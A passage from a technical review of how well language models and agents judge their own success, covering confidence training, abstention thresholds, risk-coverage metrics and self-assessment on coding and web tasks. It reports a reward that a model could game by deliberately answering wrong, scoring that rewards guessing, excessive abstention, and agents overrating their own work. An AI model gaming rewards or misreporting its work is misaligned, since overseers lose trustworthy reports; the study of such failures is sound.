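- Models with a higher meta-I₂ᵣ gain more accuracy from answering only the half of the questions on which they are most confident.

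The paper also reports that Gemma's confidence is the least informative on both question sets, but in its corrected figures Mistral's is lower on Natural Questions (0.085 against Gemma's 0.108). The order of the z-ROC slopes is the same on both sets, with Mistral's the lowest and the Llama base model's the highest. However, the base model's slope of 1.18 on TriviaQA is hard to reconcile with the 0.78 that Cacioli's temperature study reported for the same model and questions.

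The new labels still contain errors. In a further check of 630 answers, 18.4% of those the new scorer still rejected were correct, and this rate differed between models by a factor of 2.4. An error of that size could easily reorder models with similar scores, so the broad findings are more reliable than the exact ranking.

### Can training improve self-knowledge?

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* tried to train self-knowledge directly, using a method called ESMA. The method makes many copies of a model, each with small random changes to its weights. Each copy answers trivia questions and, in separate conversations, replies "yes" or "no" when asked whether it knows each answer. A copy earns 2 points for a right answer with a "yes", nothing for a wrong answer with a "yes", and 1 point for any answer with a "no". The method then shifts the model's weights towards those of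 the copies that scored best, and repeats the process.

If the reward had depended only on whether the "yes" or "no" matched the correctness of the answer, a model could have earned full reward by getting every question wrong on purpose and always saying "no". The points for right answers prevent this, but they also allow training to improve the answers themselves.

| Model | Right answers | "Yes" to knowing | Type-2 d′ |
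| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 43% → 42% | 54% → 38% | 0.20 → 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36% → 51% | 18% → 51% | 0.29 → 1.02 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50% → 61% | 36% → 68% | 0.64 → 0.94 |
| Gemma3 4B | 47% → 56% | 19% → 53% | 0.04 → 0.92 |
| Llama3.2 3B | 54% → 56% | 15% → 58% | 0.20 → 0.89 |

Type-2 d′ was 0.94 for GPT 5.2, 0.95 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.68 for Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini's "yes" or "no" matched its performance on 91% of questions, less than the 93% it would have scored by always saying "yes".

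Type-2 d′ is a weak basis for these comparisons because it can move with the criterion, and training greatly changed how often the models said "yes". The type-2 AUC is better evidence because a shift in the criterion alone could not raise it. The researchers computed it from the probability each model gave to "yes" relative to "no". It rose to about 0.75 for all three Qwen models, with the 3B model starting at 0.60.

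Greater ability could explain part of the gain for the models whose accuracy rose by 9 to 16 points. It can't explain the gain for the smallest Qwen model, which answered slightly fewer questions correctly after training, or much of the gain for Llama, whose accuracy rose by only two points. Something about how these models judge themselves must have changed.

As with P(IK), the models judge each question without seeing their own attempt at it, so they may still have learned only a cue to which questions tend to be easy. That cue helps most when a test mixes easy and hard questions.

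In one of two further tests, the researchers dropped the separate question about knowing and told the models to reply "I don't know" when they didn't know the answer. The 3B model's choice between answering and declining matched its actual knowledge on 78% of questions, up from 60%, and the other two Qwen models improved by 7 and 12 points. The models' training had not included this instruction, so they had learned more than how to respond to one phrasing. But a cue about question difficulty would carry over to the new wording just as well, and the match rate also depends on how readily a model declines.

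The other test was meant to rule out familiar topics as a cue. The researchers taught the smallest Qwen model facts about invented events, then applied ESMA using ordinary trivia. On questions about the invented events, type-2 d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.65, which they take as evidence that the model uses its own internal state. But the share of its "yes" or "no" judgments that were right fell from 54% to 49%. Always saying "no" would also have scored 49%, since the model answered 51% of the questions correctly.

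The exact figures are consistent only if the trained model said "no" to more than 99.9% of these questions. In that case, the d′ of 0.65 depends on very few "yes" answers, and the test provides almost no evidence about whether the model can recognize newly learned facts. An AUC computed from the underlying probabilities would be much more useful.

A more direct test would compare the trained model with another of similar ability but different training data, as Kadavath and colleagues did for P(IK). If the trained model's confidence predicted its own successes better than it predicted the other model's, at least some of what it learned would be about itself.

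## Setting the threshold for answering, acting or declining

Acting on confidence ratings requires a threshold. The AUC doesn't determine one because it summarizes performance across all possible thresholds. The best threshold depends on how often the agent succeeds and on the value of a success or a failure, so two people using the same agent may need different thresholds.

### Deriving the best criterion

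Suppose a success gains G points, a failure costs L points and declining is worth nothing. If the agent would succeed at a task with probability p, attempting it is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average. This is above zero when

p/(1 − p) > L/G

The left side is the odds of success. Before anyone looks at the rating, the odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures. By Bayes' rule, a rating multiplies these odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how common the rating is among successes divided by how common it is among failures. The agent should therefore act when

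likelihood ratio > (failures ÷ successes) × (cost of a failure ÷ gain from a success)

The rule doesn't require bell curves. The agent with six-step ratings gave a 6 to 40 of its 100 successes and 10 of its 100 failures, so the likelihood ratio for a 6 is 4. It gave a 5 to 20 successes and 10 failures, a ratio of 2. If a failure loses three times as many points as a success gains, the ratio has to exceed 3, so the agent should attempt only the tasks it rates 6. At one point per success, those tasks earn 40 − 30 = 10 points. Attempting the 5s as well would reduce the total to 60 − 60 = 0.

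The slope of the ROC curve at each point is the likelihood ratio at that criterion. The more harm a failure does, the further the best criterion moves towards the steep left end of the curve.

If the ratings are calibrated probabilities, the rule is to act when p exceeds L/(L + G), which is 0.75 in this example. The rule needs no separate term for the base rate because a calibrated probability already includes it.

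### A worked case

Suppose an agent faces 100 tasks and would succeed on 60 of them. A success earns 1 point, a failure loses 3 and declining scores 0. The agent's ratings have a d′ of 1.35, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.83. Under the rule, the agent attempts a task only when the likelihood ratio exceeds (40/60) × 3 = 2.

In the equal-variance model, the likelihood ratio at a distance x above the midpoint is e^(d′x). This ratio equals 2 when x = ln(2)/1.35 = 0.51, so the best criterion is c = 0.51. The hit rate there is Φ(1.35/2 − 0.51) = 0.56, and the false-alarm rate is Φ(−1.35/2 − 0.51) = 0.12. The table shows the average results for this criterion and several others.

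| Threshold | c | Successes | Failures | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decline everything | | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strict | 1.00 | 22.4 | 1.9 | +17 |
| Best | 0.51 | 33.9 | 4.7 | +20 |
| Neutral | 0 | 45.0 | 10.0 | +15 |
| Lenient | −1.00 | 57.2 | 25.1 | −18 |
| Attempt everything | | 60 | 40 | −60 |

The AUC is 0.83 in every row. Better ratings would raise the best possible score, to about +34 with a d′ of 2, but a badly placed threshold can lose far more points than better ratings would add. The lenient threshold would be the best choice if each failure lost only about 0.4 points.

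A threshold that is too strict is safer here than one that is too lenient. It misses some of the gains but keeps the score above zero, while a lenient one can lose up to 60 points.

The threshold is also easy to confuse with the average success rate, which is higher. The best threshold accepts tasks with at least a 75% chance of success. Most of the accepted tasks are well above that minimum, so only 12% of attempts fail. If an agent lowered the threshold until 25% of attempts failed, it would score exactly zero, because each failure cancels out three successes.

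A threshold can also go out of date. If the agent moves to harder work with the same d′, it might succeed on only 30 tasks out of 100. Keeping c at 0.51 would then lose about 8 points. The required likelihood ratio is now 7, so the best c is 1.44, which earns about 3 points.

### Where the option to decline came from

The observers in early signal detection experiments usually had to answer yes or no. C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, analysed a third option in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). The machine could reject a character it was unsure of, perhaps leaving it for a person to read. Chow's rule is to reject when the most probable reading has a probability below 1 − t, where

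t = (cost of rejecting − cost of being right) ÷ (cost of being wrong − cost of being right)

A gain counts as a negative cost, so the payoffs in the worked case give t = (0 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.25. The machine should reject anything with a probability below 0.75, the same threshold as before.

Robert Hampton gave monkeys a similar option in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember* (2001). A monkey saw a picture and, after a delay, could take a memory test on it or decline. On some trials, it had to take the test. A correct answer earned a preferred food, a wrong answer earned nothing, and declining always earned a less preferred food. If the less preferred food is worth 60% as much as the preferred one, the monkey should take the test only when its chance of being right is above 60%.

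The monkeys did better on tests they chose than on tests forced on them. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* recounts that their accuracy fell as the delay grew longer and that they declined tests after long delays. But when they had a choice, their accuracy stayed high even after long delays. A monkey that declined only because it had learned that long delays usually lead to failure would do no better on chosen tests than on forced tests with the same delay.

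Later work supports this reading. The review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* reports that monkeys also tended to decline when the experimenters had shown them no picture to remember. *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* found the same advantage for chosen tests when monkeys had to remember which of two images came first.

Comparing chosen and forced trials also works for an agent. The agent in the worked case succeeds on 60% of tasks when it has to attempt them all, and on 88% of those it chooses to attempt when it uses the best threshold. If it declined at random, both figures would be 60%.

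### The risk–coverage curve

Machine learning researchers call the option to decline selective prediction or selective classification. Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener developed its theory in *On the foundations of noise-free selective classification* (2010), and Yonatan Geifman and El-Yaniv applied it to deep neural networks in *Selective classification for deep neural networks* (2017). The usual graph plots selective risk (the share of attempts that fail) against coverage (the share of tasks attempted).

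Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, add a second measure called generalized risk. It also counts the failures that the agent attempts, but divides them by all the tasks, including the ones it declines. The worked case gives these curves:

| Threshold | Coverage | Selective risk | Generalized risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
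| Strict | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Best | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Neutral | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Lenient | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Attempt everything | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A plot of failure rate against the share of tasks handled lets a user who can tolerate a 12% failure rate see that the agent will handle 39% of the tasks. This plot is often more practical than the ROC curve, whose axes require knowing how many tasks would have succeeded, but its figures apply only while the base rate stays the same.

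The area under the selective risk curve, or AURC, is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. It is about 0.18 in the worked case. At full coverage, selective risk always equals the agent's overall failure rate, so the AURC depends on both how often the agent succeeds and how well it ranks its tasks. An agent that succeeds on 60% of tasks and ranks every success above every failure has an AURC of 0.09. An agent that succeeds on 95% of tasks and rates them at random has an AURC of 0.05, which looks better even though its ratings don't distinguish successes from failures.

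Researchers often try to remove this effect by subtracting the best AURC possible at the same accuracy, but Traub and colleagues point out that the result still depends on accuracy. They accept combining accuracy and ranking, since both help to prevent undetected failures, but object to how the AURC does it.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks in order of confidence, most confident first. Failing the first task raises the selective risk at every level of coverage, most of all when the agent has attempted only a few tasks. It adds 0.052 to the AURC, while failing the eleventh adds only 0.023. A few confident failures can therefore dominate the AURC. With generalized risk, the same two failures add 0.010 and 0.009.

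Traub and colleagues recommend the area under the generalized risk curve, or AUGRC, which is the average share of all tasks that the agent attempts and fails. If a is the share of tasks that would succeed, then

AUGRC = (1 − AUC) × a × (1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

In the worked case, the AUGRC is 0.17 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.08, or 0.12. The second term is what the AUGRC would be with perfect ranking, so subtracting it leaves a measure proportional to the ranking errors. Raising either the AUC or the accuracy always improves the AUGRC, which isn't true of the AURC.

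When Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence measures on six image datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. On one dataset, the AURC gave a better score to a system with lower accuracy and worse confidence ranking, because its rival had a few very confident failures. Those failures were on ambiguous or mislabelled images, so the AURC may be especially sensitive to labelling errors.

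A confident failure can still deserve extra weight, for instance if the user will accept only the agent's safest 10% of tasks. Neither area includes the payoffs, so someone who knows the payoffs can do better by calculating the expected score at each threshold, as in the worked case. The areas are more useful for comparing methods before anyone knows how the methods will be used.

### Do language models use confidence when they decline?

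A user can apply a threshold to an agent's ratings, but many agents decide for themselves whether to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tests whether confidence controls that decision. In the first phase, GPT-4o answered 1,000 four-option factual questions and got 63.7% right. The researchers measured its confidence as the probability it gave to its chosen option, rescaled to match its accuracy on other questions.

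In the second phase, the model saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. It was told that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its confidence in the first phase predicted which ones. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect as the question's difficulty or wording. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%, which would be the right threshold if a wrong answer did 3.3 times as much harm as a correct answer did good.

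But GPT-4o did not apply this threshold sharply. Accuracy on the questions it answered was 69.1%, only about five points higher than when it had to answer everything. With the reported AUC of 0.90 for its confidence, answering only the 43% of questions it was most confident about would give at least 81% accuracy whatever the shape of the confidence distributions, and about 94% in the equal-variance model. The comparison is rough because the AUC comes from a different set of questions, and the model's preferred answer changed on 18% of trials once it could abstain. Even so, the model seems to have left much of the information in its confidence unused.

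In the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence causally affects abstention, using the open model Gemma 3 27B. They calculated the average difference in internal activations between high-confidence and low-confidence trials, then added or subtracted it while the model responded to new questions. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions without this steering. Steering towards low confidence raised the rate to 66.5%, and steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

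This shows that the model's internal state affects whether it abstains, but it is weaker evidence that confidence is the relevant part of that state. The researchers chose the high- and low-confidence trials by how far the probability of the best answer exceeded the probability of abstaining, so the direction they added may partly represent a preference for answering. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence, but their measure of that shift includes the probability of the abstain option, which largely determines the outcome they are trying to explain.

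In the fourth phase, the researchers told the models to abstain below a stated level of confidence, which they varied from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it was much too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a stated threshold of only 46%. Gemma barely responded to the original instructions, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and kept the one that worked best. They also left out a Llama model that had abstained on only 4% of questions in the second phase. The results therefore describe models that do abstain, and an instruction that works for one model may do little for another.

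In all four models tested, the confidence the model stated in words also predicted abstention, even after accounting for the probabilities, although it was worse than they were at separating right answers from wrong ones. A model may therefore base its decision to decline on a weaker signal than the best one available. A user with access to the probabilities will probably get more dependable results by applying a threshold directly than by asking the model to apply it.

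### Scoring that rewards guessing

How readily a model declines may depend on how developers score it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual scoring encourages guessing. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Under the payoff rule, the penalty for a wrong answer is then zero, so the best threshold is also zero and a model should answer however unsure it is. They checked ten widely used tests, and nine scored this way. The tenth, WildBench, might give some credit for admitting uncertainty, but possibly less than for a fair answer with factual errors.

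Their remedy is to state the payoffs in the question. For example, the question might include an instruction to answer only if more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points, as in the worked case, although the preprint misprints it as 2.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The last two columns apply penalties to their results, in points per 100 questions:

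| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score if errors cost 1 | Score if errors cost 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −5 | −46 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56 | −210 |

The model o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but makes nearly four times as many errors. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini could answer at least as many questions correctly, so its lower original accuracy came from its stricter criterion for answering.

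The researchers also told four larger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the penalty for an error. In all cases but one, the models declined more as the penalty rose. But all four scored below zero when the penalty was 3 or 9 points. Any agent can score zero by declining everything, whatever its AUC, so a negative score means that the criterion is too lenient for the payoffs. The models moved their criteria in the right direction, as in Servajean and Servajean's tests of warnings about risk, but not far enough.

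A simple fix had the model answer twice and decline if the answers disagreed. Under the usual scoring, this lowered accuracy for all four models, in one case from 71% to 61%. When the scoring deducted 1 point for each error and the rules were stated, the same fix raised all four scores. A developer who looks only at accuracy would therefore reject a change that prevents many errors.

The incentive is clear, but these experiments don't show how much of models' guessing it causes. They changed the instructions given to finished models and the way answers were scored, but did not train any model under different rules. Users also rarely state how much harm an error would do, so a model that follows stated penalties well may still choose a poor threshold in ordinary use.

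### Questions with no answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that training matters. It tested 20 models on questions from 20 datasets, including more than 35,000 that a model should not answer definitively. Some of these, for example, had a false premise or left out a necessary fact, such as a dog's weight in a question about its medicine. A smaller language model judged whether each response was an abstention and agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample.

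Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less often, on average, than the models they were built from, and were worse at abstaining even on maths and science questions. Letting one of them reason for longer raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed flat or fell. In a separate series of models saved at successive stages of training, abstention fell after a stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers, as one would expect from Kalai and colleagues' argument.

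The main measure in AbstentionBench is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. In signal detection terms, this is the correct-rejection rate if answerable questions are the signal trials. A drop in recall could mean that a model has become worse at recognizing unanswerable questions, or only that it is more likely to answer any question. The reasoning models sometimes expressed doubt in their working and then gave a definite answer, which suggests that the criterion is at least part of the problem. A system prompt describing when to abstain also raised recall without much loss of precision, the share of abstentions that were justified.

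Later studies have found similar problems in newer models:

- *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave six models 6,069 pairs of images and instructions for a robot. They abstained on 41.3% of instructions about a missing object, but on only 2.6% of those that could refer to more than one object. More reasoning made GPT 5.4 abstain less.
- *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reasoning models still had a larger gap between answering and abstaining than their ordinary counterparts. They also wrote at length on questions they should have declined.
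- *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) set thresholds on the confidence that Claude Sonnet 4.5 stated from 1 to 5. On questions about documents, higher thresholds gave progressively better decisions about when to abstain.

*DeclineCraft* (2026) reports how often ten models abstained on unanswerable questions and how often they attempted answerable ones. Each question opens with a short scenario about a player. Removing the scenario raised the rate of correct abstention from 50.9% to 57.4%, while the share of answerable questions attempted hardly changed. A shift in the criterion would normally have changed both rates, so the scenarios seem to have made it harder for the models to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. A stricter threshold would also raise correct abstention, but it would make the models decline more answerable questions.

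## Testing predictions of success on long tasks

Most of the trials so far have been single questions. An agent that repairs a large program may take dozens of steps, but the whole repair is still one trial that either succeeds or fails. A researcher can ask for a confidence rating before, during, or after the work, and the agent has different evidence each time.

| When the agent gives its rating | What it has seen | What the rating could decide |
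| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the attempt | The task, and perhaps the files | Whether to start |
| During the attempt | Its steps so far and their results | Whether to continue, change course or ask for help |
| After the attempt | The finished work | Whether to submit it, check it or start again |

In all three cases, the success label is usually whether the whole attempt succeeds. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defends this choice for ratings given partway through, because a long task may have many valid routes and it is often unclear whether a single step was right.

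A forecast made before an attempt has limited accuracy, because the same agent may solve a task once and fail it the next time. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) ran nine models four times each on long programming tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of the steps but solved only 18.5% of the tasks. Gemini 4 Argon solved 27.5% of the tasks at least once but succeeded on only 10.1% of all its attempts, so it failed 63% of its attempts at the tasks it sometimes solved. Even a forecaster that knew which tasks those were couldn't have predicted which attempts would succeed.

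In several experiments, agents' ratings of their own success midway through a task or after finishing it were no better than forecasts made before starting. The later ratings should have been better, because by then the agent could see how the attempt was going.

### Forecasts for short coding tasks

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (December 2025), Casey Barkan, Sid Black and Oliver Sourbut reported three experiments. The first is the test on 1,140 Python tasks mentioned earlier. It covered Llama, GPT and Claude models, the newest of which were GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All the models were overconfident, even though the researchers warned them in the prompt that attempting a problem and failing would be a very serious mistake.

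More capable models were not generally better at predicting their success. Within the Llama and GPT families, neither overconfidence nor AUC varied consistently with general ability. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed to have a higher AUC, but most Claude models still had a lower AUC than several Llama and GPT models.

### Earning more by accepting less

In the second experiment, the models had to act on their predictions. Each model was offered nine contracts in a row, each for one Python task. Accepting a contract earned $1 if the code passed its tests and lost $1 if it failed, while declining earned nothing. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success, then accepted or declined. It could see its earlier contracts and the results of those it had accepted.

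Barkan and colleagues built the sequences from 271 tasks that all of the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. Each contract had an equal chance of coming from either group, so accepting or declining every contract would earn zero on average. They used 512 sequences, one for each possible pattern of solvable and unsolvable tasks in a series of nine, and adjusted the tasks slightly for GPT 5.1 and Sonnet 4.5, which came out later.

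If we count accepting a solvable task as a hit and accepting an unsolvable one as a false alarm, the average profit per contract in dollars is

profit = ½(H − F)

A perfect judge would earn 50 cents per contract. In the equal-variance model, the profit is highest at the neutral criterion, which accepts half of the contracts. The table shows how sensitivity and the criterion affect it:

| d′ | AUC | c | Contracts accepted | Profit per contract |
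| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0.76 | −1.5 | 91% | 7 cents |
| 1.2 | 0.80 | −1.5 | 90% | 8 cents |
| 1.0 | 0.76 | 0 | 50% | 19 cents |

A lenient agent gains almost nothing here from a better AUC, but it nearly triples its profit by becoming stricter.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptance rate to about 50% by the fifth contract, and its profits rose, but its AUC did not improve. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 also earned much more by the ninth contract, with only slight gains in AUC. The researchers attribute most of the extra profit to the drop in acceptances, which in signal detection terms is a shift in criterion with little change in sensitivity. GPT 4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts and made about zero profit throughout.

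The models still needed some sensitivity to profit from this, because a model that declined half of its contracts at random would have earned nothing. Experience of failure therefore seems to have helped these models use information they already had.

The prompt probably helped too. It told the models that accepting a contract and then failing was a sign of overconfidence, and that they should be "more judicious in the future", so we can't tell how far the results alone would have moved the criterion. The models could also do well just by recognizing what is hard for language models in general, as with P(IK), because the original models had all solved the same tasks and failed the same tasks.

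The models' decisions were consistent with their stated probabilities. For each model, a single cut-off in stated probability at each level of accumulated profit predicted nearly all of its choices. The cut-offs suggested that every model was averse to risk. For example, a model with no profit yet that accepts only at 70% or above treats losing $1 as about 2.3 times as bad as earning $1 is good, because 0.7 × 1 = 0.3 × 2.33. But these models overestimated their chances, so their actual chance of success when they stated 70% might have been about 50%. A model that had learned to discount its own estimates would look just as averse to risk, and these data don't show which explanation is right.

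### A rating after every step

The third experiment used SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent has to fix a reported problem in a software project. The model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command. It estimated its chance of fixing the problem after each call and again after submitting its work. The researchers tested ten configurations of OpenAI and Claude models, including GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched on.

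The researchers had expected the models' estimates to improve as the models became familiar with each task, but only four of the ten had a significantly higher AUC after submitting than after the first call: GPT-4o, GPT 4.1, o1 and GPT 5.1 without reasoning. The reasoning models did no better than the others. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident.

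The AUC of the Sonnet models rose in the early steps, then fell below where it had started. The models became confident quickly on tasks they would solve and more slowly on tasks they would fail. Suppose a model's rating climbs from 60% to 95% within ten calls on a task it will solve, but takes sixty calls to climb from 50% to 95% on one it will fail. The ratings are far apart after ten calls but equal after sixty. AUC recovered for several Sonnet models when they were asked to reflect on their submitted work, so they hadn't lost the information that distinguished the tasks they solved from those they failed.

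The researchers carried a model's last rating forward once it had submitted, so the AUC at a late step, such as the sixtieth call, covers finished tasks as well as those still in progress. A pooled AUC also reflects both the model's foresight and differences in task difficulty and in how far each attempt has got.

### Forecasts and reviews on harder tasks

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, compared all three points in time on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. These tasks are harder, and a typical solution changes about 107 lines across four files. They used GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

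One agent attempted the task, and a separate agent built on the same model estimated its chance of success. The forecaster saw the task and could read the project's files. The reviewer also saw the finished patch. In a second kind of review, the prompt told the reviewer to look for bugs before giving an estimate. The table gives the average prediction for each condition, with the AUC in brackets:

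| Model | Actual success | Forecast before | Review after | Review looking for bugs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

Gemini's reviewers predicted 77% success for an agent that succeeded 22% of the time, and its forecasters were even further off. The overconfidence appears in every combination of model and method and is far too large to be chance. Across all of them, 62% of the predictions about failed attempts were 70% or higher, so someone who accepted work whenever the prediction was at least 70% would have a false-alarm rate of 0.62.

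The low AUCs are a worse problem than the overconfidence, because a user could correct for overconfidence using past results. With an AUC of 0.51, Gemini's reviews give almost no indication of which attempts succeeded.

The study's more surprising result is that forecasts had a higher AUC than ordinary reviews for all three models, although the reviewers had more information. The evidence for this is much weaker, and no single difference is significant. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% interval runs from 0.50 to 0.75 for forecasts and from 0.46 to 0.70 for reviews. Kaddour and colleagues point to the agreement among the three models, but if there were no real differences, three independent comparisons would all favor the same method a quarter of the time. These three were not fully independent, because they used the same 100 tasks.

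Estimates made 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through an attempt were hardly more informative. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 37% and then to 17%, below its actual success rate. GPT's fell from 67% to 47%. But the estimates fell by about as much on attempts that would succeed as on attempts that would fail, and Claude's fell slightly further on the successes. Gemini's AUC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, but GPT's stayed close to 0.5 and Claude's fell from 0.62 to 0.52.

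Barkan and colleagues found that Claude models grew more confident as they worked, whereas a Claude model in Kaddour and colleagues' study grew less confident. The two studies used different models, tasks and prompts, and Kaddour and colleagues told the monitoring agent to consider signs of confusion. Whether confidence rises or falls during a task may depend largely on how the researcher asks about it.

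### Why might a review be worse than a forecast?

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a patch anchors the reviewer on how plausible it looks. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The forecaster gave a 45% chance of success because the agent would have to know the exact name of an option without looking it up. The reviewer saw a tidy patch with sound logic and gave it 82%, but the patch failed.

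If anchoring is the cause, telling the reviewer to look for bugs should help. This instruction raised Claude's AUC from 0.55 to 0.64, the same as for forecasts. Gemini's AUC also rose, from 0.51 to 0.57, but GPT's fell from 0.58 to 0.55. These results only partly support the anchoring explanation, and the differences are again within the range of chance.

The bug-hunting prompt lowered GPT's average estimate by 11 points on successful patches and 12 points on failed ones, which looks like another shift in the criterion. Claude's average fell by 8 and 16 points and Gemini's by 5 and 18, so these two models may have gained some sensitivity. A user who only wants realistic probabilities from GPT can get them more easily by rescaling the estimates from the ordinary reviews, which reduced the average calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-hunting prompt. Because GPT's AUC is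 only 0.58, rescaling mostly moves every estimate towards the average success rate.

A model might also be overconfident because it favours its own work. The researchers tested this on 25 tasks by having GPT and Gemini review each other's patches. GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher than its own, at 91% to 72%. Favouritism can't explain overconfidence that also appears when the models review each other's patches. The higher ratings for GPT's patches may be partly deserved, since those patches succeeded more often.

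These explanations all leave out a restriction on the reviewers, who could read the patched project but couldn't run it because the researchers wanted to keep them from seeing the test results. Most programmers would find it hard to judge a four-file change without running it. An agent checking its own work can usually run it, so it may learn a good deal more from finishing the task.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Last Step Matters*. They tested five open-weight models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, on research questions that required long web searches. The agents stated their confidence at every step. The average AUC was about 0.60 halfway through and still below 0.70 at 90% of the way, but it jumped to 0.85 at the last step, when the attempt was finished.

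Li and colleagues attribute the late jump to agents changing their line of search. On one set of questions, agents explicitly changed direction in 87% of attempts, with an average of 8.5 changes per attempt. Partway through, an agent may report low confidence because it is in a dead end it is about to leave, or high confidence because it is following a promising lead that later fails. Confidence became more closely related to the outcome after the last change of direction, even when the researchers compared only tasks of similar difficulty.

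Coding agents change direction less often, perhaps because their earlier edits stay in place. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks in which agents could run commands and see the output, three of the models had AUCs between 0.66 and 0.78 at the halfway point and between 0.79 and 0.87 at the end. The comparison with Kaddour and colleagues is loose, because the models and tasks differ and a wide range of difficulty can raise an AUC. Still, it suggests that their reviewers did badly partly because they couldn't test anything.

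In the research tasks, stopping every agent whose confidence was below 90% at the halfway point would catch 96% of the failures. But this is little better than stopping agents at random, because 64% of the stopped attempts would have failed, compared with 62% of all attempts. Waiting until the end and restarting the attempts with low confidence gave higher accuracy for a similar number of steps.

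### Newer models

The models in these studies are now well behind the best available, and newer ones seem to err in a different direction. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) includes a small study in which agents had to rebuild a program without seeing its source code, then score their own work from 0 to 100. Hidden tests determined the true score. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by an average of 20 points and gave themselves high scores even on failed tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol still overestimated its scores, sometimes claiming more than 90 for work that scored below 50. But Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its scores, typically by more than 10 points.

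This doesn't necessarily mean that Opus 5 judges its own competence better. The earlier pair often gave themselves scores near 80 while passing 60% to 65% of the tests on average, whereas Opus 5 passed about 97%. An agent that always gives itself 85 will look overconfident when its work is mediocre and underconfident when its work is excellent. On one very large program, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both gave themselves about 70, but their true scores were 7 and 14.5. An AUC would help settle the question, but Ofengenden and Andriushchenko don't report one.

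In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) found a similar shift towards caution with a simpler question. Agents handling customers' phone and internet problems had to end each message by naming the stage the task had reached. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 named the right stage in at most 12% of the messages sent partway through a task, but in almost 90% of those sent after it was complete. GPT-6 Astra was right in every message partway through, once the researchers had removed some formatting that their software couldn't read, but in only 48% of messages after completion. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash also did better during the task than after it.

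When these newer models misjudged a finished task, they always named an earlier stage. If "done" counts as "yes", they made many misses and few false alarms. Wording may explain some of the misses, because an agent that had correctly transferred a customer to a person might not consider the problem solved.

### Recognizing a blocked task and acting on it

A confidence rating is useful only if something depends on it. Chen and colleagues, whose matched pairs of feasible and blocked tasks appeared earlier, tested whether GPT-5.5 acts on what it recognizes. They started with tasks that an agent could complete and changed a requirement or the environment to create three kinds of blocked version:

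- **Infeasible:** something necessary is missing, such as records that never existed.
- **Ambiguous:** the requirements conflict or leave out something essential.
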